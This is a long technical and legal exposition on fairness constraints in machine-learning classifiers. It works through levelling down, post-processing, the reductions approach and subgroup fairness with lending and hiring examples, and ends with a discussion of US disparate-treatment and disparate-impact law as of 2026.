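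Hardt and colleagues see these costs as an incentive for the lender to collect better data. Under either error-rate criterion, the lender loses money until its predictions improve, so the burden of uncertainty shifts from the applicants to the lender.

The percentages apply only to this imaginary lender. Default on any account is much more common (18 percent at a score of 620) than default on a particular new loan (about 2 percent at the same score). Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome partly because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly. The ranking of the criteria is therefore more informative than the exact profits.

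### Levelling down

Equal opportunity does not benefit group 2 in the 200-applicant example. Starting from its original decisions, the lender lowers group 1's true positive rate from 0.9 to 0.7 by refusing 12 more good borrowers, and leaves every decision in group 2 unchanged. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a long-standing objection to egalitarianism, the view that equality is valuable in itself. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give an extreme case in which ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only forty units. If each person got an equal share of four, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight.

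The lender could instead raise group 2's true positive rate to 0.9. Using only the original decisions, it would have to reverse two-thirds of its refusals in that group, lending to 6 more good borrowers and 42 more defaulters. Accuracy would drop to 67 percent. Levelling down reduces accuracy less because the lender cannot tell the good borrowers it refused from the rest. With the scores from the earlier example, it could lend to 6 more good borrowers while adding only 7 defaulters.

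The lender can reach decision-rate parity by cutting group 1's approvals from 62 to 28 or by raising group 2's from 28 to 62. The two options are almost equally accurate, with an average of 55.2 errors for the first and 55.5 for the second. A program that maximizes accuracy will choose the first and deny loans to 34 people in group 1 it would otherwise have approved, to avoid about a quarter of one error, because its objective doesn't count how many people receive a loan.

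In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that fairness methods often behave this way in practice, and that researchers rarely measure or report enough to justify it. They objected that equality of some rate had become the default aim, even where the real complaint is that one group's rate is too low. They proposed "levelling up" through minimum-rate constraints, which require every group to reach a certain selection rate, precision or true positive rate but do not require the groups' rates to be equal.

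If the lender had to approve at least 80 percent of good borrowers in each group, group 1 would keep all its loans. In group 2, the lender would have to reverse a third of its refusals, adding 3 good borrowers and 21 defaulters, for an accuracy of 76 percent. If it used the scores, it could instead approve half of the 13 borderline applicants by lot, adding 3 good borrowers and 3 or 4 defaulters, for an accuracy of about 85 percent. If the minimum were 70 percent, the original classifier would already meet it, and nothing would change for group 2.

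Hertweck and colleagues defend a role for equality by separating two questions. The first is what each person should ideally receive, which a theory of justice answers. The second is whether real classifiers, which always fall short of that ideal, do so more for some groups than others. They call this structural injustice, and comparing group rates is a way to look for it. Suppose a policy meets the basic needs of everyone in one group and 90 percent of another. Someone who thinks 90 percent is enough for any group can set that as the minimum, but someone who takes the difference as a sign of structural injustice has to compare the groups. This is a good reason to measure gaps but a weaker reason to close them by any available means, and Hertweck and colleagues accept that enforcing equality can leave all groups worse off.

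According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone include the distinction in their definition of unfairness. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it for that group without unreasonable loss to others. Refusing 12 good borrowers in group 1 does not remove this unfairness, because it does not make the model more accurate for the disadvantaged group.

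A designer can also require equality but forbid losses to any group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* rules out levelling down by combining equality with a baseline for each group, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adds a no-harm condition to group fairness. Another option is to give priority to the worst-off group instead of to equality. In the model of *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's.

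Sometimes a loss to one group is unavoidable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down from losses that follow from limited resources. If the lender has money for exactly 90 loans, the number it originally made, every loan it adds in group 2 must come from group 1. Equal opportunity would then mean a true positive rate of about 0.74 in both groups, with 9 fewer good borrowers approved in group 1 and 1 more in group 2. The earlier adjustment, by contrast, cut the total number of loans from 90 to 76.

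Levelling down also happens in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce demographic differences in who sees advertisements for opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences the settlement measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The settlement did not require total views to stay the same, so Meta could comply while reducing access to opportunities.

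### Improving the predictions instead

A lender can avoid the choice between levelling up and levelling down if it learns to predict better for group 2. Chen and colleagues offer a way to find out what that would take. They divide each group's error rate into three parts:

error rate = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier makes, because people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Bias, in the technical sense used here, is the error that arises when the type of model cannot fit the group's pattern, as when the model can only draw a straight boundary and the pattern is curved. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample, and it tends to be larger for small groups.

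More records reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Noise shrinks only if the lender measures something new, such as rent payments for people with short credit histories. Chen and colleagues prove that when the groups' noise differs, no model can equalize their error rates without new information or some added bias or variance. The lottery in group 1 adds variance by making the lender's decisions there less reliable, to match those in group 2, where the lender knows less about applicants.

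To judge whether more records would help, a designer can train the classifier on samples of increasing size and fit each group's error rate to the curve αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of records and δ is the error that would remain however much similar data was added. To decide what else to measure, the designer can look for clusters of similar people in which the gap between groups is especially large. In one study's hospital data, the accuracy of mortality predictions for cancer patients differed between groups by as much as 20 percent. A designer could use that cluster to decide which further medical facts to record.

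Collecting better data cannot always replace fairness constraints. New data cost money and may not exist, and noise is hard to estimate when there are many features. Chen and colleagues also do not address biased labels, which more records of the same kind would reproduce. Like them, Hardt and colleagues, who invented post-processing, would improve the data first, and they recommend adjusting the decisions only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

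### When adjusting afterwards is nearly optimal

Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing can do as well as training with the constraint from the start, even though it doesn't use an applicant's features. Suppose the lender knows the ideal score, which is each applicant's true probability of repaying given all their features and their group. Among people in the same group with the same ideal score, any classifier that satisfies equalized odds approves some share, say 30 percent. A lottery that approves 30 percent of those people at random produces the same error rates on average, because they all have the same chance of repaying. Using such a lottery at every score in each group gives a derived predictor that is just as good as the original classifier.

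Nobody knows the ideal score, but a close estimate is enough. Let d be the largest difference, for any group, label and threshold, between the share of people who pass the threshold on the estimated score and the share who pass it on the ideal one. Then post-processing the estimated score can achieve

expected loss ≤ lowest expected loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

If no share is off by more than one percentage point, the error rate is at most 2.8 points above the lowest that any classifier with equalized odds could achieve. The theorem does not limit the gap in accuracy between that best fair classifier and the original one, so the total loss of accuracy may still be large.

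Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that post-processing can fail badly without a good score. In a loan version of their example, half of all applicants would repay. Group 1 makes up 95 percent of those who would repay, and group 2 makes up 95 percent of those who would not. In both groups, 90 percent of those who would repay have a steady job, compared with 10 percent of those who would default.

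The most accurate classifier ignores jobs, approving everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, and is right 95 percent of the time. This puts group 1 at the point (1, 1) and group 2 at (0, 0), so both polygons collapse into the diagonal. Any derived predictor with equalized odds therefore approves good borrowers and defaulters at the same rate and is 50 percent accurate. Approving everyone with a steady job would also have satisfied equalized odds, with 90 percent accuracy. If both features became more reliable, with jobs still wrong twice as often as group membership, the job-based classifier's accuracy would approach 100 percent while the adjusted one's stayed at 50 percent.

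The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes a score close to the true probabilities, whereas the counterexample starts from decisions that are merely the most accurate. The true probabilities of repaying are:

| | Steady job | No steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group 2 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

At a threshold of 50 percent, having a steady job doesn't change anyone's decision. But the scores still reflect who has one, so thresholds of 80 percent for group 1 and 20 percent for group 2 approve exactly the people with steady jobs. Post-processing the scores then finds the 90 percent solution. Rounding the scores to decisions first removes the information needed to find it.

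The lender's choice of training loss therefore matters. With unlimited data and a free choice of model, minimizing the squared error recovers the true probabilities, and Woodworth and colleagues note that the favourable result extends to other strictly convex losses. Minimizing the number of errors, or the hinge loss that support vector machines use, does not require the model to learn a difference that never changes a decision.

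Even with squared error, the adjustment fails if the model is too restricted. Suppose the lender's model may use only one feature, and group membership predicts repayment slightly better than jobs do. The model then uses group membership and ignores jobs. The adjustment reduces it to a constant score of ½, with an average squared error of 0.25, while a fair model based on jobs would have an error of at most 0.09. Since every lender has finite data and must restrict its model somehow, Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training itself has to take fairness into account.

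Experiments are needed to show how often such failures occur. The failures did not appear in Cruz and Hardt's large comparison. Cruz and Hardt suggest that methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably come close to the ideal score on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

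## Training methods with guarantees on error-rate gaps

The failures that Woodworth and colleagues found are a reason to impose equalized odds during training. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraints do this only indirectly, and their solver may stop at a poor solution. In 2018 several teams published methods that constrain the error rates directly, and proved how close the results come to the best possible. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, reduced the problem to a series of ordinary training runs in which some people's records count more than others'.

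### Error rates as linear constraints

Agarwal and colleagues write equalized odds as a set of equations between averages. For each group z and true label y,

E[ŷ | z, y] = E[ŷ | y]

The left side is the approval rate for people with that group and label, and the right side is the approval rate for everyone with that label. The lender with 200 applicants approved 90 percent of group 1's good borrowers and 70 percent of group 2's, compared with 83.3 percent of all good borrowers (75 of 90). It approved 20 percent of group 1's future defaulters and 10 percent of group 2's, compared with 13.6 percent of all future defaulters. Each equation becomes two inequalities, which keep the group's rate from being too far above or below the overall rate. Two groups and two labels therefore give eight constraints, and the designer chooses how much slack each one allows.

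These constraints are linear in the decisions because each average covers a fixed set of people. Decision-rate parity and equal opportunity are also linear, but equal false discovery rates are not, because their denominators change during training.

The constraints are still awkward functions of the classifier's weights, however. Agarwal and colleagues get around this by letting the final product be a mixture Q of several classifiers. For each decision, the lender draws one of them at random, according to fixed proportions. The mixture's error rates are weighted averages of its members' error rates, so they are linear in the proportions. The constrained problem then has a Lagrangian, a single formula that adds a charge for each violation to the error:

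L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × violationₖ(Q)

A violation is the amount by which a gap exceeds its slack, and it is negative if the gap is smaller than the slack. Each λₖ is a weight of zero or more on a violation. Training becomes a game in which a learner picks a mixture of classifiers to minimize L and an opponent sets the weights to maximize it. The opponent gains by raising the weight on any constraint the learner violates. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its choice, and the learner's mixture is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraints. The weights may sum to at most B, so the mixture found in practice satisfies the constraints only approximately.

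### One round with small numbers

Suppose the lender wants only equal opportunity, with no slack, and sets B = 2. There are four constraints, each with a running score θₖ that starts at zero. The opponent computes the prices as

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ))

so each price starts at 2/5 = 0.4. The prices for being above and below the average cancel out, and the learner trains as usual. Say this produces the lender's original classifier. The opponent then adds η times each violation to the matching θ, where η is a step size, here 1:

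| Constraint | Violation | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 not above average | 0.067 | 0.400 | 0.426 |
| Group 1 not below average | −0.067 | 0.400 | 0.373 |
| Group 2 not above average | −0.133 | 0.400 | 0.349 |
| Group 2 not below average | 0.133 | 0.400 | 0.455 |

The method is called exponentiated gradient because each update multiplies a price by the exponential of its violation before rescaling. The net price is now 0.053 for approving good borrowers in group 1 and −0.106 for approving those in group 2, which is a subsidy. To turn these into costs for individuals, the algorithm divides each net price by the group's good borrowers as a share of all applicants, then subtracts the sum of the net prices divided by the share of all good borrowers:

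group 1: 0.053/0.30 − (−0.053)/0.45 ≈ 0.3

group 2: −0.106/0.15 − (−0.053)/0.45 ≈ −0.6

Refusing a good borrower is an error and carries a penalty of 1. Approving one carries a penalty of 0.3 in group 1 and −0.6 in group 2, so approval lowers the penalty by 0.7 in group 1 and 1.6 in group 2. The learner therefore retrains with a weight of 0.7 on group 1's good borrowers, 1.6 on group 2's and 1 on everyone else. The learning algorithm only has to handle weighted records and needs no built-in notion of fairness.

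The new weights are close to the 0.75 and 1.5 that Kamiran and Calders's reweighing gives the same people. But reweighing computes its weights once, from the labels, and can leave the decisions unchanged. Here the opponent measures each new classifier's actual rates and adjusts the penalties. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by switching, and outputs the average of all the classifiers trained so far.

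### Why the output is a mixture

Suppose the lender can see only whether applicants have a steady job, and will accept a gap of 10 points in true positive rates. Approving everyone with a steady job makes 30 errors but has a gap of 20 points. Refusing everyone has no gap and makes 90 errors. If λ is the price of exceeding the limit, the two rules cost the learner

steady job: 0.15 + 0.1λ

refuse everyone: 0.45 − 0.1λ

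The learner selects the first rule when the penalty is below 1.5 and the second when it is above 1.5. The penalty keeps crossing 1.5, so the learner keeps switching and never settles on one rule. Using each rule half the time gives a gap of exactly 10 points and an average of 60 errors, or 70 percent accuracy. The best single rule within the limit, refusing everyone, is 55 percent accurate.

The drawback of the mixture is that chance decides some applications, as in the lotteries used for post-processing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a deterministic version, which tries a grid of penalty weights for violating the fairness constraints and keeps the best single classifier. On test data it performed very similarly to the mixture. For equalized odds, the grid has two dimensions with two groups but six with four groups, which is too many to search.

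### What the guarantee says

With high probability, the mixture satisfies two bounds on new people drawn from the same population:

error ≤ lowest error of any mixture that meets the constraints + a term of order 1/√n

gap for group z and label y ≤ allowed slack + a term of order 1/√n(z, y)

Here n is the number of training records and n(z, y) is the number with group z and label y. The benchmark in the first bound includes only mixtures of the chosen type of model, such as linear classifiers. Unlike the theorem for post-processing, the bounds don't require a nearly ideal score, and the finished classifier doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

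The proof also allows for stopping early. On the training data, the gaps can exceed their slack by up to (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 2, as in the example, this bound is at least 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Raising B to 100 lowers it to about one point, but the number of rounds that might be needed grows with the square of B.

A larger assumption is that the learner finds the best classifier for any set of weights. Woodworth and colleagues proved that learning a classifier under equalized odds is computationally hard. The reduction moves this difficulty into the weighted training problem, which can also be hard in the worst case. Learners used in practice, such as logistic regression, minimize a smooth substitute for the number of errors, so the guarantee does not strictly hold for them, though it still gives reason to expect good results.

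Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets: Census Income, COMPAS, a Dutch census and a study of law students. They trained on three-quarters of each and tested on the rest. Their method matched or beat post-processing, reweighing and relabelling, within statistical uncertainty. Post-processing left no detectable gap but sometimes made more errors, and reweighing often left a substantial gap. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census.

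### Three other approaches

Donini and colleagues (2018) proposed fair empirical risk minimization, which is closer to the covariance constraint. It requires the average loss to be about the same in each group, according to *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023), which tests it with support vector machines. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the framework has bounds on both error and unfairness. To make training tractable, Donini and colleagues replace the jump in the loss with a straight line. Equal opportunity then requires good borrowers in both groups to have the same average score. This keeps the problem convex but has the same weakness as zero covariance.

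Celis and colleagues, whose method for false discovery rates appeared earlier, prove that their classifier is approximately optimal for a wider range of measures than the reduction can handle. Their proof assumes that the algorithm can look up the true probability of any relevant event, such as repayment among people with certain features. A lender has to estimate these probabilities, and estimation was the weak point of their COMPAS experiment.

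Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, dealt with models such as neural networks, whose objective isn't convex and which take a lot of computation to retrain in every round. These models learn by small steps that follow the slope of the loss, but an error rate has no useful slope. The paper's method therefore gives the two players different formulas. The learner uses a smooth proxy for each constraint, while the opponent sets the penalty weights using the real rates. If the proxy overstates a violation and the real constraint is met with room to spare, the opponent stops raising that constraint's weight.

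They prove that this yields a nearly optimal mixture of classifiers that nearly satisfies the real constraints, and that the mixture needs at most one more classifier than there are constraints. The proof assumes a solver that can find the best model for given constraint weights. In practice they use ordinary gradient steps, which may not find that model, and their single-classifier version has no guarantee. They also argue for constraints over penalties because a requirement of 80 percent recall in one country means the same thing however many other requirements there are, while the effect of a penalty depends on all the other penalties.

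### Constraints that fail on new people

Exactly equal error rates between groups are often impossible to achieve on a training set. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of two people in one group and three in the other, all with the same label. The first group's error rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates match only if the classifier treats all five people alike. Even if the rates matched exactly on a larger sample, they would almost certainly not match exactly in the population.

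The smallest combination of group and label sets the limit on what anyone can know. The lender's 20-point gap in true positive rates rests on 60 good borrowers in group 1 and 30 in group 2. If they are a random sample, the margin of error is about 18 points, and the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a simple test can distinguish a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of records exceeds

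16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × share of the rarest combination)

For a 10-point gap, 95 percent confidence and a rarest combination that makes up 15 percent of applicants, the formula requires about 69,000 applicants. It covers the worst case and is very cautious. By the usual approximation, about 2,600 applicants would be enough to measure the lender's gap to within 5 points. Under both calculations, the number of records needed grows tenfold if the rarest combination is one-tenth as common, and fourfold if the gap to be detected is halved.

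Those figures are for a classifier chosen in advance. Training is harder because the algorithm searches through many classifiers for one that looks fair on the training records, and some of that apparent fairness will be due to chance. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* that a classifier that barely satisfies the 80 percent rule in training should therefore be expected to miss it slightly on new records.

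They address this by splitting the data. The learner fits the model on one part, and the opponent sets the penalties by measuring violations on the other. The model may have millions of weights, but only a handful of penalties depend on the second part, so they can't overfit it much. The bound on violations therefore depends on the size of the second part and the number of constraints, not on the model's complexity. The bound on accuracy still depends on that complexity, and the learner has fewer records to train on. In experiments, splitting the data made the constraints hold better on new people, even where the theorems did not apply.

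Woodworth and colleagues had already split the data in a method for equalized odds. It trains a classifier under approximate constraints on one half, then post-processes it with the other half. They prove that the method makes nearly the best possible use of the data, though the first step is computationally hard.

### Combinations of protected attributes

A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint for each protected attribute separately and still treat people with a particular combination of them very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population evenly split by race and sex, with labels unrelated to either. The classifier gives a positive decision to all Black men and white women, and to no Black women or white men. Men, women, Black people and white people each have a positive decision rate of 50 percent and a false positive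 rate of 50 percent.

Rule mining had searched past decisions for such combinations, and Zafar and colleagues suggested adding a constraint for each one. That works for two attributes, but the number of combinations doubles with each further yes-or-no attribute, and with numerical attributes it can be infinite. Nor can a designer simply protect every possible subset, because one of them consists of exactly the people whom the classifier gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect every subgroup that a fairly simple rule can define from the protected attributes. For false positives, they require

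(share of all people who are in the subgroup and have negative labels) × |subgroup's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

The first factor keeps the requirement from depending on a few people, but it also weakens the requirement for minorities. With γ = 0.005, a subgroup's error rate can differ from the average by up to 5 points if its negatives make up 10 percent of the population, and by up to 50 points if they make up 1 percent.

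Finding the worst-treated subgroup is a prediction problem, because a rule that uses only protected attributes to predict who gets a false positive also describes a mistreated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove that the two problems are essentially equivalent. Auditing for such subgroups is therefore computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do it well.

Their training method extends the game of Agarwal and colleagues. In each round, an Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a Learner retrains with a penalty for it. If both can solve their weighted classification problems exactly, the resulting classifier's error is within ν of the lowest possible, and its largest violation exceeds γ by at most a multiple of ν. The algorithm in the proof is impractical because it requires over 100 million rounds for 2,000 records, ν = 0.05 and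 95 percent confidence. The experiments use a simpler version in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour. This version is guaranteed only to converge eventually.

Kearns and colleagues first tested their method on 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. They treated 18 attributes as protected, most of them about race. Without constraints, the classifier had an error rate of 12 percent and a worst violation of about 0.025. Removing the violation entirely raised the error rate to 21 percent, compared with 30 percent for predicting low crime everywhere. A compromise between the two was more attractive, with an error rate of 16 percent and a violation below 0.005. For a subgroup with a tenth of the population, that means reducing a gap of about 26 percentage points to less than 5.

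Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, then tested whether constraints on single attributes were enough. They added data on law students, school pupils and incomes, and compared their algorithm with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method that used single-attribute constraints. Those constraints left much larger subgroup violations on three of the four datasets, but did almost as well as the subgroup algorithm on the law student data. The law student and income datasets both have few protected attributes, yet the income data showed a large difference, so having few attributes does not guarantee that single-attribute constraints will be enough.

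Their Auditor is a heuristic and could overlook a mistreated subgroup. To check, they examined each of 400 subgroups defined by two attributes of the communities. After 1,300 rounds, the largest violation had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028, so the Auditor had not missed anything important among them. On the income data, the algorithm had still not settled after about 180,000 rounds, although it produced useful classifiers along the way.

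All these results are for the training data. For the smallest dataset, with 396 pupils and five protected attributes, they don't show whether the subgroups would fare equally well in another school year. According to the theory, they will if there is enough data, and more complicated subgroups require more.

### More than two classes

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the reduction to classifiers that choose among several classes, such as grades of a disease. Its version of equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true label, each group has the same chance of receiving each prediction. No class has to be the favourable one. With five classes and two groups, there are 50 equations instead of 4, and the records must include all ten combinations of group and label. The learner receives a weight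 for each class and trains on the class with the highest weight.

They prove that, on the training data, the algorithm approaches the best mixture as the rounds increase, up to the learner's own error. They also let designers impose decision-rate parity and equalized odds together. If the lender's base rates are 60 and 30 percent, however, both conditions can hold exactly only if the lender approves good borrowers and defaulters at the same rate, so any useful result must come from the slack allowed in the constraints.

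Boubekraoui and colleagues report better results than existing methods, and improvements in fairness of up to 92 percent, in ten-fold cross-validation on seven multi-class and three binary datasets. All the datasets are tabular, and one covers wine quality, with the type of wine as the protected attribute.

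## Using the protected attribute in training but not in decisions

A lender that trains a classifier with Zafar and colleagues' constraints, or with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, has to know the group of everyone in the training records but not of anyone who applies later. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes.

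Zafar and colleagues designed their constraints to use the protected attribute only in training, for two reasons. Decision-makers may not have the attribute, for example because of privacy rules, and laws against disparate treatment may forbid them to use it. Separate thresholds for each group fail in both cases because they require the attribute at decision time. Training-only use also needs less data, since a bank could collect ethnicity from a few thousand past customers who agree to give it and never ask applicants.

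Under the technical definition, a classifier trained this way avoids disparate treatment because z is not an input, so changing only z cannot change the decision. Lipton and colleagues call this property treatment parity, to distinguish it from the legal concept, and argue that a classifier can have it and still do much of what the law is supposed to prevent.

### Reconstructing the group from other features

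Suppose the other features determine a person's group exactly, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Then any rule f(x, z) that treats the groups differently can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which does not take z as an input. In Census Income, a flexible classifier could use the "relationship" attribute to require a score of 0.6 from husbands and 0.4 from wives without receiving a column for sex. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat the rule more leniently when it is written without z.

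The other features rarely determine the protected attribute exactly, but they usually carry some information about it. If they carried none, a classifier that doesn't use the attribute would already have equal decision rates across groups. To close a gap, training has to change how the classifier uses features that correlate with group, and this affects individuals according to how typical of a group their features are.

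Under Song and colleagues' formula for the best blind classifier, applicants whose features are typical of group 1 need a higher probability of repayment to be approved, whatever their actual group. A member of group 2 who resembles group 1 therefore faces the stricter standard, even though the constraint exists to help group 2. Since this is already the best blind classifier, improving the algorithm would not remove the problem.

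### Why open thresholds lose less accuracy

Let p be a person's true probability of repaying, given their features and their group. Approving that person is correct with probability p, and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p. If the lender has already decided what share of each group to approve, it makes the fewest errors by setting one threshold per group and approving the people with the highest p in each.

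Lipton and colleagues' theorem follows from this. If a blind rule approves the same share of each group as the best rule under a limit on the gap or ratio of decision rates, it is less accurate than that rule unless the two make the same decisions. For example, suppose a lender will approve one of two applicants in group 2, whose repayment probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Approving the first gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 correct decisions on average, and approving the second gives 0.8. A blind rule may approve the second because her features are more typical of group 2. The group's approval rate is the same either way, so the blind rule loses accuracy without improving parity.

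The theorem assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities, and it doesn't cover equal opportunity. But a lender who knows those probabilities can always ignore group membership, so access to group membership can't make the best available rule worse under any fairness condition. In practice, the loss from withholding it can be large. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment on New York police stops, withholding race from the constrained classifier lowered its accuracy by another eight percentage points.

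### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women, to show what the blind rule does to individuals. The employer had hired on work experience alone, and an applicant's chance of being hired passed 50 percent at about ten years. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

A classifier trained with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint on 70 percent of the records and tested on the rest came close to parity, hiring women at 1.05 times the rate for men, but it did this by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women because their hair was short, even though they had at least 12 years of experience, which under the old practice gave an applicant a 99 percent chance of being hired. It also hired several long-haired men who had too little experience.

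Lipton and colleagues accept that no employer would knowingly use hair length, but deleting it doesn't fix the method. Experience would then be the only feature, and a single cutoff on experience could equalize men's and women's hiring rates only by hiring almost everyone or almost no one. The constraint gives designers a reason to add features like hair length, which predict sex but not performance, because they allow parity with less loss of accuracy. An employer with separate thresholds for men and women could hire the most experienced of each.

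### The admissions experiment

Lipton and colleagues then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Faculty reviewers had rated men and women as good enough at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers added discrimination by changing the labels of 25 percent of the successful women to rejections. They trained on half the records and tested on the other half:

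| | Women's admission rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 71.4% |
| Covariance constraint, strictest setting | 77.6% |
| Separate thresholds, same accuracy as the constraint | 78.3% |
| Separate thresholds, under 1 percent less accuracy | about 100% |

At equal accuracy, the thresholds' advantage is less than one point, too small to matter. It matters more that the constraint could not reduce the disparity any further. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, so the classifier probably had little information about gender to use.

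The constraint caused 43 students to be rejected who would otherwise have been admitted, and five of them were women whose other features looked typical of men. Five is few in a test set of about 4,500, but a lower threshold for women would have harmed none of the five.

Another comparison used five public datasets. When matched to the constrained classifier's accuracy, separate thresholds brought the ratio of decision rates to about 100 percent on four of them, while the constraint did so on one. On Census Income, the constraint lowered the ratio from 31 to 29 percent, while the thresholds raised it to 53 percent. These results probably make the constraint look worse than it is. Zafar and colleagues had nearly closed the gap on Census Income with the same method. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the constrained classifier lost eight points of accuracy and became slightly less fair,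 which suggests that the optimization went wrong. The theorem is therefore better evidence for thresholds than this comparison is.

### Is race-aware training disparate treatment?

A method that performs worse may still be the only lawful one. American legal scholars disagree about whether using the protected attribute only in training is legally safer than openly setting different decision thresholds for each group, and about whether either is lawful.

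Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". Government bodies that use these methods therefore run a serious risk of violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the cases on university admissions increasingly rule out fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, similarly argues that an employer's race-aware fairness constraint is disparate treatment under Title VII, and that the most promising defence is to present it as a voluntary affirmative action plan. The employer would then have to show that the constraint addresses a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category without unnecessarily harming other workers.

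Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, disagrees with both articles about where to start. She argues that a court should first ask whether a particular method discriminates at all, since employers may lawfully take race into account in many ways, such as advertising more widely to attract minority applicants. On her analysis, collecting more data about a minority or dropping a biased performance rating raises no legal problem, but choosing a fixed share of top scorers from each racial group probably does. Title VII expressly prohibits different cutoffs by race on employment tests used in hiring and promotion. A program that only reads résumés might not count as a test, and the prohibition doesn't extend to lending, but courts would still be suspicious of anything that resembles a quota.

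The approach that Lipton and colleagues prefer for its accuracy therefore carries more legal risk. Using the attribute only in training can also be plainly illegal, as when an employer uses race to find proxies that will exclude a minority. When the aim is to reduce a disparity, Kim considers the law quite uncertain. A designer who can give a substantive reason for each change, such as the unreliability of a certain feature, is in a stronger legal position than one who adjusts the model until its outcomes are proportional. A covariance constraint set to zero therefore looks vulnerable, even though the finished classifier never receives anyone's race. A constraint on error rates may be easier to defend, since it doesn't aim at proportional outcomes.

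Kim also argues that a rejected white applicant would struggle to prove that race-aware design caused the rejection. No single correct model exists for comparison, and retraining on a slightly different sample can change an individual's result. This argument is more convincing for choices about data than for constraints, because a designer who adds a constraint can train the same model without it and list the people whose decisions changed, as Lipton and colleagues did with their 43 students.

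Zafar and colleagues cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' exam, as a ruling against forcing outcomes to be proportional. Kim reads it more narrowly. The Supreme Court stressed the expectations of candidates who had already studied for and taken the exam, and said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to people of every race. Imposing a constraint before anyone applies is fairly similar to designing such a test, and Lipton and colleagues make the same observation about training-only methods. Changing the rule after seeing who would be selected is closer to what New Haven did.

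In 2022, Kim found no case law on these methods. The next year, in *Students for Fair Admissions*, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling didn't concern algorithms, but it weakened affirmative action as a defence, so it now matters more whether Kim is right that some race-aware methods don't need that defence.

### The law in late 2026

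The US government has meanwhile largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, which gave designers a legal reason to equalize decision rates. In Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and ordered a review of pending cases about credit and housing. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close every charge based only on disparate impact by the end of the month, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The agency did so, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), and a former Amazon delivery driver whose charge it closed has sued.

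An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits under Title VII, as Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* points out. Many state civil rights laws impose the same kind of liability, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, although the order directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides them.

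Federal agencies are now less likely to object if a company's classifier produces a gap in decision rates, but a rejected applicant can still sue over a constraint meant to close that gap. The order criticizes disparate-impact liability for pushing businesses into "racial balancing", a hostile but recognizable description of decision-rate parity.

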